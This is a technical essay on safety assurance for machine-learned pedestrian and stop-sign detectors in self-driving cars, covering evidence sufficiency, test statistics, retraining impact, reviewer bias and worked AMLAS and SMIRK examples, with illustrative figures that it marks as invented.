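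Invented figures can illustrate the effect of independence. Suppose the assistant misreads a requirement in one task out of 100, and a separate tester independently makes the same mistake equally often. Both will then misread it in about one task in 10,000. If the tests are based on the assistant's reading, that rises to one in 100. With a second assistant from another vendor as the tester, the rate falls somewhere in between, since both assistants may have learned from the same flawed examples online. Someone who knows the requirement should work out a few expected answers by hand before seeing the code, though in this case the answer for one small box would have been enough.

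Human review of the finished code is a weaker defence than it looks. Siddique worries that people who check a hazard list overlook hazards missing from it, and a reviewer reading tidy code next to passing tests may likewise overlook what is missing.

AI-written tests can still be very useful if the right answers come from something other than the AI assistant. Li and colleagues had a language model alter existing tests for PyTorch's compiler so that they resembled the conditions behind known faults. The altered tests exposed 23 new faults. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and rated 14 as high priority. A compiled model's output can be checked against the uncompiled model's output. A pedestrian detector's output can only be checked against labels, which is a good reason to have people label the verification images. If an AI system labels both the training and the test images, the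 same omissions can appear in both and go unnoticed, as can also happen when annotators share a rule.

### Retraining and updates

After a change, the team has to decide which parts of its argument still hold. The FAA's procedure for modified software is a change impact analysis, in which engineers identify each change, work out what it affects and repeat the verification the analysis calls for. The next table applies this kind of analysis to the pedestrian detector, using the claims in the 2025 version of AMLAS. In that version, G6.3 is the claim that integration tests show the deployment is sufficient.

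| Change | Claims that reopen | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the runtime library | G6.2, G6.3 | Comparison with the old version, and verification on the car's computer |
| New camera | G3.3, G5.1, G6.2, G6.3 | Relevance check on the old images, and verification with images from the new camera |
| Retraining on more data under the same labelling rule | G3.3, G4.2, G4.3, G5.1, G6.3 | Checks on the added data, and all tests of the model |
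| Corrected labelling rule | G3.2 and all the claims for retraining | Relabelling of both training and test images, then retraining and all tests |
| Use on country roads as well as city streets | All, from G1.1 | Everything, starting with the hazard analysis |

After an update to the training framework, the team needs to revisit G4.3 and G4.7 the next time it trains a model. The update does not require revisiting any part of the safety argument for a model already in service.

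In ordinary software, an impact analysis often saves work by showing that a change to one module doesn't affect another. Engineers can't rely on this inside a retrained model, because fifty new images of cyclists can shift weights that also affect the detection of children. The team therefore has to repeat every safety test, however small the addition. Paterson and colleagues apply their whole deployment process to updates as well as to the first release.

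Updating a model can also cause errors in software that has not changed. For example, a braking program might ignore detections with a confidence below 0.5. A retrained model could detect more people than the old one when tested alone with a newly tuned threshold, but if its confidence scores are about 0.1 lower, the car will brake for fewer people than before because the braking program still uses 0.5. Only an integration test with the real braking program would reveal this.

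A real improvement on average can still leave some people worse off. In this example, the test set has 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of whom use wheelchairs.

| Group | Missed by the old model | Missed by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 people without wheelchairs | 441 (4.5 per cent) | 343 (3.5 per cent) |
| 200 people in wheelchairs | 10 (5 per cent) | 40 (20 per cent) |
| All 10,000 | 451 (4.51 per cent) | 383 (3.83 per cent) |

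Both models meet an overall limit of 5 per cent, and the new one looks clearly better. A team that compares only the totals would release it and quadruple the misses among wheelchair users. Scoring wheelchair users separately would show the regression, provided the test includes enough of them. With 20 in the test instead of 200, the same rates would mean one miss for the old model and four for the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

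Besides scoring each group, the team can list the pedestrians that the old model found and the new one misses. There are at least 30 in this example, and someone can look through them in an hour for a common feature that the group definitions don't cover. The team must test both models on the same images to make this list, but verification data become less independent each time the team reuses them. The team therefore needs a fixed set for comparing versions and a fresh set, not used with any earlier version, for deciding whether the new one meets its safety requirements.

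## How much evidence is enough

The pedestrian team now has label audits, test scores, a development log and tool reports, and somebody has to decide whether they support the process and artefact claims well enough. Under York's Principle 4+1, the answer depends on risk, as Hawkins and colleagues illustrate with two systems. If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the aircraft could go out of control with nothing else to prevent it, so the project used triple redundancy and supported its testing with mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a computerised reactor protection system and a second, hard-wired one. Because the two fail in sufficiently different ways, the engineers could accept less evidence for the software than if it had worked alone.

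### Relevance and trustworthiness

A test report can be accurate and still have little to do with the claim it is meant to support. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, therefore ask how directly a piece of evidence addresses the claim and how much of the claim it covers. When two pieces of evidence overlap, their combined coverage is less than the sum of the two. If half of driving conditions are dark, half are wet and 30 per cent are both, then tests covering all the dark conditions and tests covering all the wet ones together cover 70 per cent of conditions.

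Weaver and colleagues also sort evidence by its role. Direct evidence, such as test results, shows that the software meets the goal. Backing evidence, such as records that the testers used the version that went into the car, shows that the direct evidence is sound. Most claims at the bottom of an argument need both. If the support is still too weak, a team can add reinforcement evidence, such as the service record of similar products, to argue that the software meets a stricter target than the tests alone could support.

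The trustworthiness of evidence depends on how people produced it. In *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins and Kelly grade each software contribution to a hazard as critical, high, medium or low, then set expectations for five aspects of the work.

| Aspect | Low | Medium or high | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A different person | A different department | A different organisation |
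| Personnel | Supervised practitioners | Experienced practitioners | Experts who know how such systems have failed |
| Method | Few or no objective pass criteria | Objective pass criteria | Systematic reasoning that the method achieves its purpose |
| Audit and review | Self-check | Audit by another department | Audit by another organisation |
| Tools | Little or no evidence that they work | Evidence that they work | Systematic reasoning that they work |

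Suppose an outside firm of experts audits the detector's labels and meets every expectation in the last column. If the firm works from the developers' labelling guide, its report is trustworthy evidence that the labels follow the guide, but the safety case needs evidence for a different claim.

### Assurance deficits

The same framework sets out how much doubt about development errors may remain. For a critical contribution, it requires absolute assurance that the software contains no such errors. For a high contribution, the supplier must have taken all reasonably practicable steps, and any remaining doubt should concern only errors that are not expected to affect safe behaviour. For a low contribution, the remaining doubt may concern errors that could affect safe behaviour.

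No learned component could meet the critical standard. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues had accepted a year earlier, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, that certainty is possible in very few situations. If the hazard analysis puts the detector in the critical class, it is sensible to redesign the car so that less depends on the detector, as the Sizewell engineers did with their software.

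Where the evidence falls short of certainty, Hawkins and colleagues propose adding a separate confidence argument to accompany the safety argument. It must give reasons for believing each step of the safety argument, identify the remaining assurance deficits, and explain why they are tolerable. A reviewer judges a deficit by asking how likely it is that filling the gap would produce evidence against the claim, and how much the safety argument would be weakened if the claim were false.

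Suppose the team has never tested the detector on wheelchair users at night. It has four ways to deal with the deficit:

- change the design, for example by adding a thermal camera;
- restrict the use, for example to daylight;
- add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument;
- strengthen the existing evidence, in this case by testing at night.

A team could collect evidence forever, so Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on a deficit to reflect the risk it carries.

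The pattern lets a team accept a deficit either because contrary evidence is unlikely or because the argument barely depends on the point. Allowing either reason alone is too lenient for learned components. In the pattern's insulin pump example, part of the case that patients do not alter their pumps is that nobody has reported it. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence about a pedestrian detector, because a person whom the car failed to detect but did not hit will seldom know that anything went wrong. For a deficit of this kind, the team should also show that the rest of the argument would still hold if the claim were false.

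### Why York avoids a single score for confidence

Hawkins and colleagues hold that, unless the evidence is purely statistical, people have to reason in words about the sources of doubt before they can put a number on it, and they don't attempt the numbers themselves. The framework's four levels grade what the software contributes to a hazard, and a reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence fits. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call that judgement unavoidably subjective and want the writer and the reader of the argument to agree on it. They object to standards that attach a fixed process to each level, because following the process may produce evidence irrelevant to the safety claim.

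Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), most of them at the assurance company DNV, argue instead that deciding whether there are enough grounds for confidence requires a way to measure confidence and carry it through the argument.

A calculation shows why York's caution is reasonable. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each. Their confidence that all ten are true should be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, if the doubts are independent, but 95 per cent if all the doubt comes from one shared cause. The result depends mostly on an assumption about how the doubts are related, which nobody has measured. Methods for such calculations have also had little testing with practising engineers. The calculations are useful for working out what an assumption implies, but a numerical threshold is a poor way to decide whether a whole safety case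 is acceptable.

### What failure-free tests can show

Statistics apply most directly to testing. Suppose the team wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. As in a label audit that finds no errors, the number of independent tests *n* must satisfy 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2. The team needs 2,995 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total required rises to about 4,740.

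The detector has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 2,000 encounters, it easily meets the requirement but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. Even at one failure in 10,000, the chance is only 74 per cent. A team planning such a test should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after a single failure. Otherwise it may be tempted to find a reason to discard that result.

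Low failure rates soon become impossible to demonstrate by testing. Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally show rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Demonstrating 10⁻⁴ at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 3.4 years on one machine. The most critical aviation software corresponds to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Habli and colleagues cite Butler and Finelli's estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years (a billion hours). Demonstrating the rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about three times as long, which is more than three centuries even with a thousand machines running in parallel.

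The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the detector misses 0.1 per cent of people by day and 3 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of the test encounters are at night, the measured miss rate is about 0.25 per cent. If 30 per cent of the encounters in service are at night, the real rate is 0.97 per cent, about four times as high. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the mix of situations a self-driving car will meet, so any measured rate is an approximation.

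A requirement can also be wrong. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's argument that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe gives the example of a Tesla that drove into a lorry crossing its path in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car's automated control system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry. No number of tests confirming that the system worked as designed would have made it safe on that road.

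### Frames from the same drive

The team's detector has found the pedestrian in each of 3,000 video frames, 100 from each of 30 drives. Frames from the same drive are not independent tests, so the team may still not have enough tests.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With *m* frames per drive and a correlation *ρ* between the results of any two frames in the same drive, the frames are worth roughly this many independent tests:

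- Effective number = total frames / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)
- With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.5: 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 3,000 / 50.5 ≈ 59

With 59 failure-free tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5 per cent. If the team had treated the frames as independent, it would have claimed 0.1 per cent.

Recording more frames on the same drives hardly helps. Ten times as many frames would raise the effective number of independent tests from 59.4 to 59.9, and no number of frames would raise it above 60. More drives would help, but at 100 frames each the team would need about 1,500 drives to match 2,995 independent tests.

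The correction is approximate, and the correlation is hard to establish. If the detector never fails, its results can't show whether failures cluster. The team can instead estimate the correlation from an earlier version that did fail, or from how the detector's confidence scores vary within and between drives. If it has neither, the cautious choice is to count each drive as one test, which gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent.

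### When two lines of evidence fail together

Safety cases often support an important claim with two pieces of evidence. Suppose a label audit and a verification test both suggest that the detector finds partly hidden people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

But suppose both rely on the same labelling guide, which has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about hidden people. Whenever the guide is wrong, the audit and the test are wrong together. The chance that both mislead therefore can't fall below 5 per cent. The full calculation gives slightly more:

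- Chance that each misleads for its own reasons when the guide is right: (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.053.
- Chance that both mislead: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3 per cent.

A third check based on the same guide would lower this only to about 5.0 per cent. If people who know the safety requirement examined the guide instead, and this cut the chance of a faulty guide to 1 per cent, the two original checks would both mislead the team only about 1.3 per cent of the time. These probabilities are invented, and a real team could only guess at its own. But over a wide range of values, when two checks share a serious weakness, examining that weakness is better than adding another check that has it too.

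Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the whole argument for deficits shared by several lines of evidence. For a learned component, these are likely to be in the labelling guide, the scoring script, the simulator, the list of operating conditions and any pretrained network that also helped to label the test images. A team can check for them in an afternoon, without using probabilities, by listing what each piece of evidence relies on and looking for items that appear more than once.

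### Burton's four kinds of evidence

Burton's chain, which runs from a cause in development through a weakness in the model to a wrong output and a failure, also provides a way to choose evidence. He starts from a safety contract. For every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output of the machine-learning system *M* must satisfy the guarantees *G*:

- *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

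For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions might be daylight and a clean lens, and the guarantee might be that it finds each person within 40 metres in at least one of any three successive frames. Nobody can check this for every possible input. Burton therefore asks for a measured failure rate *λ*, with 1 − *λ* above an acceptance criterion, and adds other evidence because the measurement alone is too weak.

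| Evidence | Example for the detector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate of the whole machine-learning system | Share of test encounters in which it breaks the guarantee | Situations missing from the tests |
| Tests aimed at particular weaknesses of the model | Runs of consecutive misses, or results in fog | Weaknesses nobody thought to test |
| Measures that work during operation | Share of missed people that a comparison with radar recovers | People whom both sensors miss |
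| Measures taken during design | More night images, or a different type of model | Whether the change worked, which only the tests can show |

Tests aimed at weaknesses reveal problems that a failure rate doesn't show. Five misses in 100 frames give the same miss rate whether they are scattered or consecutive. Scattered misses may be harmless, because software later in the pipeline can fill the gaps. But at ten frames a second, five consecutive misses mean the car doesn't detect a person for half a second, in which it travels 7 metres at 50 km/h.

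Burton wants the team to measure how well operational safeguards work against each type of error separately. Suppose the camera misses 500 people in 10,000 encounters, 300 because they wear dark clothes and 200 because parked cars partly hide them. Radar finds 95 per cent of those in dark clothes but only 30 per cent of those behind cars. That leaves 15 + 140 = 155 people whom neither sensor finds. A team that had tested the radar only on people in dark clothes would have expected it to miss 5 per cent of the 500, or 25 people.

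If the evidence still falls short, the team improves the model or its safeguards and repeats the process. Burton expects that in many applications no convincing argument will be possible until the developers reduce what the system has to do, for instance by restricting where it operates. He also concedes that published safety arguments for machine learning do not yet define detailed criteria for the evidence they need, so his scheme helps a team organise its evidence more than it helps the team decide when it has enough. The scheme's main weakness is that several kinds of evidence can rest on the same labelled images.

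### Does good process evidence show anything?

Habli and colleagues quote the safety specialist Felix Redmill, who argued in 2000 that the processes the standard IEC 61508 recommends for each integrity level rest on value judgements, and that following them does not guarantee reaching that level. They also quote another safety specialist, John McDermid, who wrote a year later that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with fewer failures, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive.

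Habli and colleagues accept the criticism and argue that process evidence should only show why a reader can trust the evidence about the product. For a test report, it should show that the testers were competent and independent of the designers, that they chose and ran the test cases systematically, and that each safety requirement can be traced to its tests. The more confidence the product argument requires in a piece of evidence, the more rigorous the process behind it must be.

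This is a good answer for the trained model, but it understates the value of process evidence about data. Someone who notices that the labelling rule leaves out kneeling people has found a cause of hazardous errors, which is more useful than general reassurance that the annotators were careful. Redmill is right to be sceptical of certificates and records of training hours, but a check for a specific error can be strong evidence.

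### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

Leveson's objection in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* is more fundamental: people can always argue that a system is safe, "whether it is or not", and always produce evidence for it. She says that those who set out to prove safety will notice the evidence that supports them and interpret the rest to fit. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and that most of the ones she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect. She recommends that certification no longer be based on an argument for safety.

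She cites the investigation into the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, which she reads as placing primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite the same investigation as a criticism of how people used safety cases in practice. The two readings lead to different remedies, and a single accident is not enough evidence to show which is right.

Researchers at York now concede much of the complaint. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, assurance work that starts after the design is finished, and safety cases that are only paperwork. He thinks improving the process will help more than new notations or tools, and his method has engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

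This is the right direction, but the same engineers may look less hard for flaws once a release date depends on finding none. Leveson reports a case from her own experience in which people who were not advocates of a US missile defence system assessed it. They found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. Leveson supports the method they used, so her account is weak evidence of how that method compares with others. The case does suggest going further and having people who gain nothing from a favourable answer search for the dangers.

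Without a written safety argument, regulators would still have to decide whether to allow the car on the road, and outsiders would find it harder to see which assumptions the decision rested on.

### What about errors that nobody listed?

A claim that the team has dealt with every listed error does not cover unlisted errors, and no method can list every error. Some unlisted errors will cause failures in verification, particularly if the testers chose their scenes without seeing the developers' list. Safeguards that work regardless of a failure's cause, such as independent radar, can limit the effects of others.

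Comparing two separate analyses can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one group lists 20 hazardous errors and another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the errors, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. Together the groups have listed 23, so about two remain. If only six errors had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 50, with 21 unlisted.

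A small overlap between the two groups' lists is a clear sign that the search should continue. A large overlap is only weak evidence that the search is complete, because both groups may have used the same guidewords and missed the same errors. The estimate of how many errors remain would then be too low, so it can't support a claim that the list is complete.

### Reviewers who look for flaws

An independent reviewer is the main protection against a biased argument, but using a reviewer from another company guarantees only separate management. Spriggs (2019) observes in *Sufficient Assurance?* that engineers have had plenty of advice on presenting assurance but none on receiving it. He offers customers, regulators and outside advisers guidance on judging what is enough and where more work is needed.

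It is useful to make the reviewer write down, for each important claim, a specific counter-argument and an observation that would show which is right. The record for the pedestrian detector might look like this.

| Claim | Counter-argument | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The verification labels are correct | The guide leaves out people in unusual postures | People who have not seen the guide mark everyone in 500 images |
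| The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | The frames come from only 30 drives | A recalculation that counts drives |
| Radar compensates for missed people | A parked car can hide a person from both sensors | A track test with a dummy behind a car |
| The verifiers worked independently | They used the developers' scoring script | A second script, written from the requirement |

Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which test evidence can be misleading. The test cases may not reflect the requirement or may cover too little, and the expected answers may be incorrect. Testers may depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, and the results may be corrupted before anyone analyses them.

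If a counter-argument turns out to be right, the claim has to change. If the observation that would settle it is impractical to make, the counter-argument becomes an assurance deficit and belongs in the safety case. Deleting it because the team finds it unconvincing would bring back the bias that the exercise was meant to prevent.

There is little experimental evidence on how well reviewers catch flawed safety arguments. Hawkins and colleagues report from preliminary experience that separating the safety and confidence arguments made both arguments clearer and shortened the core one. They did not measure whether reviewers then found more mistakes. A convincing experiment would plant known flaws in an argument, give it in different forms to matched groups of reviewers, and count the flaws each group found.

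A company can estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss by planting some in a copy of the safety case. Suppose it plants ten, such as a test report for the wrong software version or a strategy that omits one of the hazards. The reviewers find six of them, along with nine genuine flaws. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 9 / 0.6 = 15 genuine flaws, and six are still in the document. The true number is probably higher, because the company can only plant flaws it has thought of, and reviewers may be more likely to miss the others.

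## A worked argument for a stop-sign detector, compared with published cases

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the 2025 version of AMLAS with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. They state its safety requirements and describe the evidence that each stage needs, but they give no test results. This section therefore uses some invented results, marked as such in the tables, to follow the argument from hazard to evidence.

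### From a missed sign to three requirements

The main hazard is that the car enters a junction where it should have stopped. The detector contributes to this hazard if it misses the sign or finds it too late. The detector can also make the car stop for a sign that is not there, and the car behind may then hit it. A car could also cause an accident by obeying a real sign that does not apply to it, for example by stopping on the main carriageway of a motorway for a sign meant only for drivers leaving at the next junction.

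Paterson and colleagues describe how to turn the danger of a missed sign into a number:

1. Decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles. This gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them.
3. Work out how many camera frames will show each sign and how many detections the car's decision software needs before it acts.
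4. Work out how far away the car must find the sign, given its top speed and its braking on a bad road.

They do not give figures for these steps, but they arrive at three requirements.

- **SR1:** the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the chance of reporting a stop sign where none exists is below 1 per cent in each frame.
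- **SR3:** the reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

By a rough calculation, SR1 gives the detector 24 chances to find the sign before the car must start reacting. At 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop. It covers the 34 metres between 80 and 46 metres from the sign in about 2.4 seconds, enough time for a camera to take 24 frames at ten frames a second.

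SR2 is less strict than it looks, because the same camera takes 36,000 frames an hour and a 1 per cent rate would mean 360 false detections. The decision software therefore has to wait for several detections before it brakes. This protects against isolated mistakes, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may fool the detector in every frame.

### Does a mean average precision of 0.90 secure the three requirements?

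Developers usually score object detectors by average precision. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and the testers rank the detections from most to least confident. Going down the list, they track recall (the share of real signs found so far) and precision (the share of detections so far that are correct). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for several classes of object.

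Paterson and colleagues translate the three requirements into a single requirement for the model, MLR1, which sets a minimum mAP of 0.90 for stop signs. They add that the team must show that this threshold satisfies all three requirements. The threshold alone satisfies none of them. For example, a test might have 10,000 frames with one stop sign each and 10,000 frames with none.

- **SR1 can fail.** A detector finds 9,000 of the signs, never finds the other 1,000 and makes no false detections. Its average precision is 0.90, but it finds signs in only 90 per cent of frames.
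- **SR2 can fail.** Another detector finds 9,600 signs and also makes 300 false detections in the empty frames, spread evenly through the ranking. Its average precision is about 0.96 × 9,600 / 9,900 ≈ 0.93, but its false detection rate is 3 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the team would have to raise the confidence threshold so far that the detector found only 32 per cent of the signs.
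- **SR3 can fail.** Suppose the car judges distance from the apparent size of the sign. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres high is 6.75 pixels high at 80 metres. A box with the same centre and half the area has an IoU of 0.5, a common pass mark, but it is only 4.8 pixels high. The car would place the sign 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres.

Requiring the predicted box to overlap the true box limits sideways error, because a box 1.2 metres to one side of a 0.75-metre sign does not touch the true box. Distance needs a separate check or sensor.

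Paterson and colleagues propose to show that an IoU violating the mAP requirement also violates SR3. The argument requires the converse, that any box violating SR3 also fails the overlap check, but the 33-metre error is a counterexample to this.

Averaging across classes can also hide a failure on stop signs. This can't happen when stop signs are the only class, but a team that averages over 43 kinds of road sign could score 0.93 on the other 42 and zero on stop signs, and still report an mAP of 0.91.

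These failures matter less if the team keeps the original requirements as pass criteria. Paterson and colleagues apply SR1 and SR2 when they choose among candidate models, and all three requirements when they test the deployed detector. mAP is then a convenient score for comparing models during training. The danger is that the model verifiers receive only MLR1 and treat it as the whole requirement.

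### Why a pooled frame rate hides a systematic error

Even with a better metric, SR1 has a deeper problem because it pools the frames of all signs. A detector can therefore meet the requirement in two very different ways. Suppose the car runs a stop sign if the detector misses the sign for ten frames in a row.

- One detector misses 5 per cent of frames, independently of one another. The chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.
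- Another detector never misses an ordinary sign but always misses one kind of sign, which makes up 5 per cent of the total. The chance that it misses the next sign ten times in a row is 5 per cent.

If each sign appears in the same number of frames, both detectors find signs in 95 per cent of frames and meet SR1. If a car with the second detector encounters 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it will run about ten of them.

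The remedy is to count approaches to signs instead of frames. A rewritten requirement could have two parts:

- **SR1a:** on each approach, the detector reports the sign in its correct location in at least 12 of the 24 frames between 80 and 46 metres. Otherwise the approach fails.
- **SR1b:** fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches fail overall, and fewer than 1 in 100 fail for each listed kind of sign, surroundings and condition.

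The figure of 12 is illustrative, and a real one would have to match what the decision software needs. If misses are independent and occur 5 per cent of the time, about 1 approach in 55 billion fails, so the first detector passes easily. The second fails on 1 approach in 20 overall and on every approach to the sign it always misses. The looser limit for each kind of sign is tolerable if the kind is rare. For a kind that makes up 5 per cent of signs, the limit allows failures on 1 in 2,000 of all approaches, which is half of the total allowance.

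To test against SR1b, the team needs 2,995 different signs without a failure for the overall limit and 299 for each listed kind, by the calculation for failure-free tests. Driving past one sign 100 times counts as one test, but repeated passes help with diagnosis. If the detector misses a sign, the team can drive past it ten more times. A miss caused by independent bad luck would almost never recur, whereas a systematic error would make the detector miss the sign again.

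SR2 needs the same treatment, with a limit on unnecessary stops per 1,000 miles and a separate limit for each listed lookalike.

The argument's top claim is now that the detector satisfies SR1a, SR1b and the other requirements on British roads. Following York's pattern, the team lists potentially hazardous errors for each stage. Three examples show how a listed error becomes part of the argument.

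### Training images from Germany

In the AMLAS example, the car will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany. One data requirement is that the images show only road signs found on UK roads, so the team has to remove images with German signs that the UK doesn't use. Another requirement is an equal number of samples for each sign in the British Highway Code. Removing images can't meet this requirement, because the German images have no samples of signs that only Britain uses.

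A detector trained on German images may make errors in Britain, even though the two countries' stop signs look almost the same. Germans drive on the right, where most of their signs stand, and a model can learn to rely on that position, but British signs are usually on the left. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but reverse the lettering. British give-way signs also carry words, while German ones are blank, so a detector that has seen lettering only on stop signs may stop the car at a give-way line.

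| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The detector misses stop signs on the left of the road |
| Safety requirement | SR1b holds for signs on the left of British roads, taken separately |
| Process claim | The team listed the differences between German and British roads that could affect detection, and collected British images for each |
| Artefact claim | None of the listed differences makes more than 1 in 100 approaches fail |
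| Evidence (invented) | A road engineer's list of 14 differences, and approaches to 320 different British signs on the left without a failure |
| Remaining deficit | Differences that are not on the list, and regions where the team did not film |

The 320 signs give an upper bound of about 0.9 per cent on the failure rate, just under the limit. They support the claim for the side of the road but provide little evidence about the other 13 differences, each of which needs its own signs. The team could save effort by filming signs that combine several differences, but then a failure would not show which difference caused it.

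### Damaged signs missing from the data

Paterson and colleagues require the detector to cope with four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must contain every viable one. In their example, the team uses a count of this kind, finds too few images of heavy rain, and adds synthetic ones.

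A count would also reveal missing damaged signs, but only if people agree on what damage is. The three damage levels are "none", "minor" and "severe". If the team files bent signs and signs with stickers under "severe", that cell is full, and nobody notices that the data contain no signs whose red has faded to pale pink. The detector may rely on the red border and background.

| Part of the argument | Content |
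|---|---|
| Failure mode | The detector misses stop signs that have faded |
| Safety requirement | SR1b holds separately for fading, graffiti, bending and missing pieces |
| Process claim | The team took its kinds of damage from road maintenance records, and annotators mark any sign that a driver must still obey |
| Artefact claim | The data contain each kind of damage, and the detector meets SR1b for each |
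| Evidence (invented) | No failures on 300 signs with graffiti, but 2 failures on 40 faded signs |
| Remaining deficit | The artefact claim is not supported for faded signs |

Here the evidence contradicts the claim, and the team cannot dismiss the result as bad luck, because a detector that just met the limit of 1 in 100 would fail two or more times in 40 approaches only about 6 per cent of the time. Suppose the team then adds synthetically faded signs to the training data and tests the retrained model on 60 real faded signs it has not used before, without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate falls to 5 per cent, which is still five times the limit.

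The safety case should report that bound and explain how the car copes with missed signs. For example, the car could use a map of stop signs, so that it slows down even if the camera misses one. The map will have its own errors, such as missing new signs, but fading does not cause them. The team would still need about 240 more faded signs to support the original claim. Synthetic signs are a poor substitute in this test because the program that generates them also produced images used to train the detector.

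### Loss of precision on the vehicle's computer

The lighter software library on the car's computer stores the model's weights at lower precision, so Paterson and colleagues ask the team to show that the converted model still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

A detection rate pooled over all frames is a particularly weak check here. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, and small, distant signs in dim light get a confidence of 0.52 from the original detector but 0.49 from the converted one. Because successive frames look alike, the converted detector misses such a sign in frame after frame until the car is closer. If this affects 2 per cent of signs, and the detector misses each of them in 14 of its 24 frames, the pooled detection rate falls by only 1.2 percentage points. A detector that started at 97 per cent would still meet SR1. But it would detect each of those signs in only ten frames, so 2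 per cent of approaches would fail SR1a, 20 times the overall limit.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The converted detector finds distant signs in dim light too late |
| Safety requirement | SR1a and SR1b hold on the car's own computer, starting from raw camera frames |
| Process claim | The images that set the converter's number ranges cover every listed condition, and the team records the version of each tool |
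| Artefact claim | The converted detector fails no approach that the original passes, except where the team has examined the failure and shown that SR1b still holds |
| Evidence (invented) | In a replay of 3,100 approaches, the original fails none and the converted detector fails 62, all in dim light. The converter's images were all from bright days. After a new conversion with dim scenes included, the detector passes 3,000 fresh approaches |
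| Remaining deficit | Conditions missing from the recordings, and any later version of the library |

This is the strongest of the three arguments because testers can compare the converted model with the original. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both models make, so it does not help with German surroundings or faded signs.

### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

Several teams have published longer arguments about real software. The most detailed is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which describes an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a car simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image to classify whether the object is a person. The system works only on rural roads by day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even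 so, its safety case consists of 34 documents and datasets.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, who could die, although the driver can still brake. The second is braking for no reason, which they call ghost braking. This can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

Their requirements partly avoid the problem with pooled frames. The detector may miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. It must also miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once in 99 per cent of sequences of five successive images. If misses were independent, a detector would need a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent or less to meet this second limit. A detector that always misses one kind of person meets it only if that kind appears in at most 1 per cent of the sequences. The limit still pools all pedestrians, so the team also scores the detector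 separately on eight subsets, such as children, running people and people at the edge of the image.

The case follows AMLAS, so it addresses development errors through data requirements, a development log and verification rather than listing errors and making a claim about each. Some of the precautions are very good. The team trained the model on three of the simulator's eight human figures, ran internal tests on two others and kept the last three for verification. A model that had only memorised the training figures would do badly in verification. The team also kept all frames from one video together when it divided the development data.

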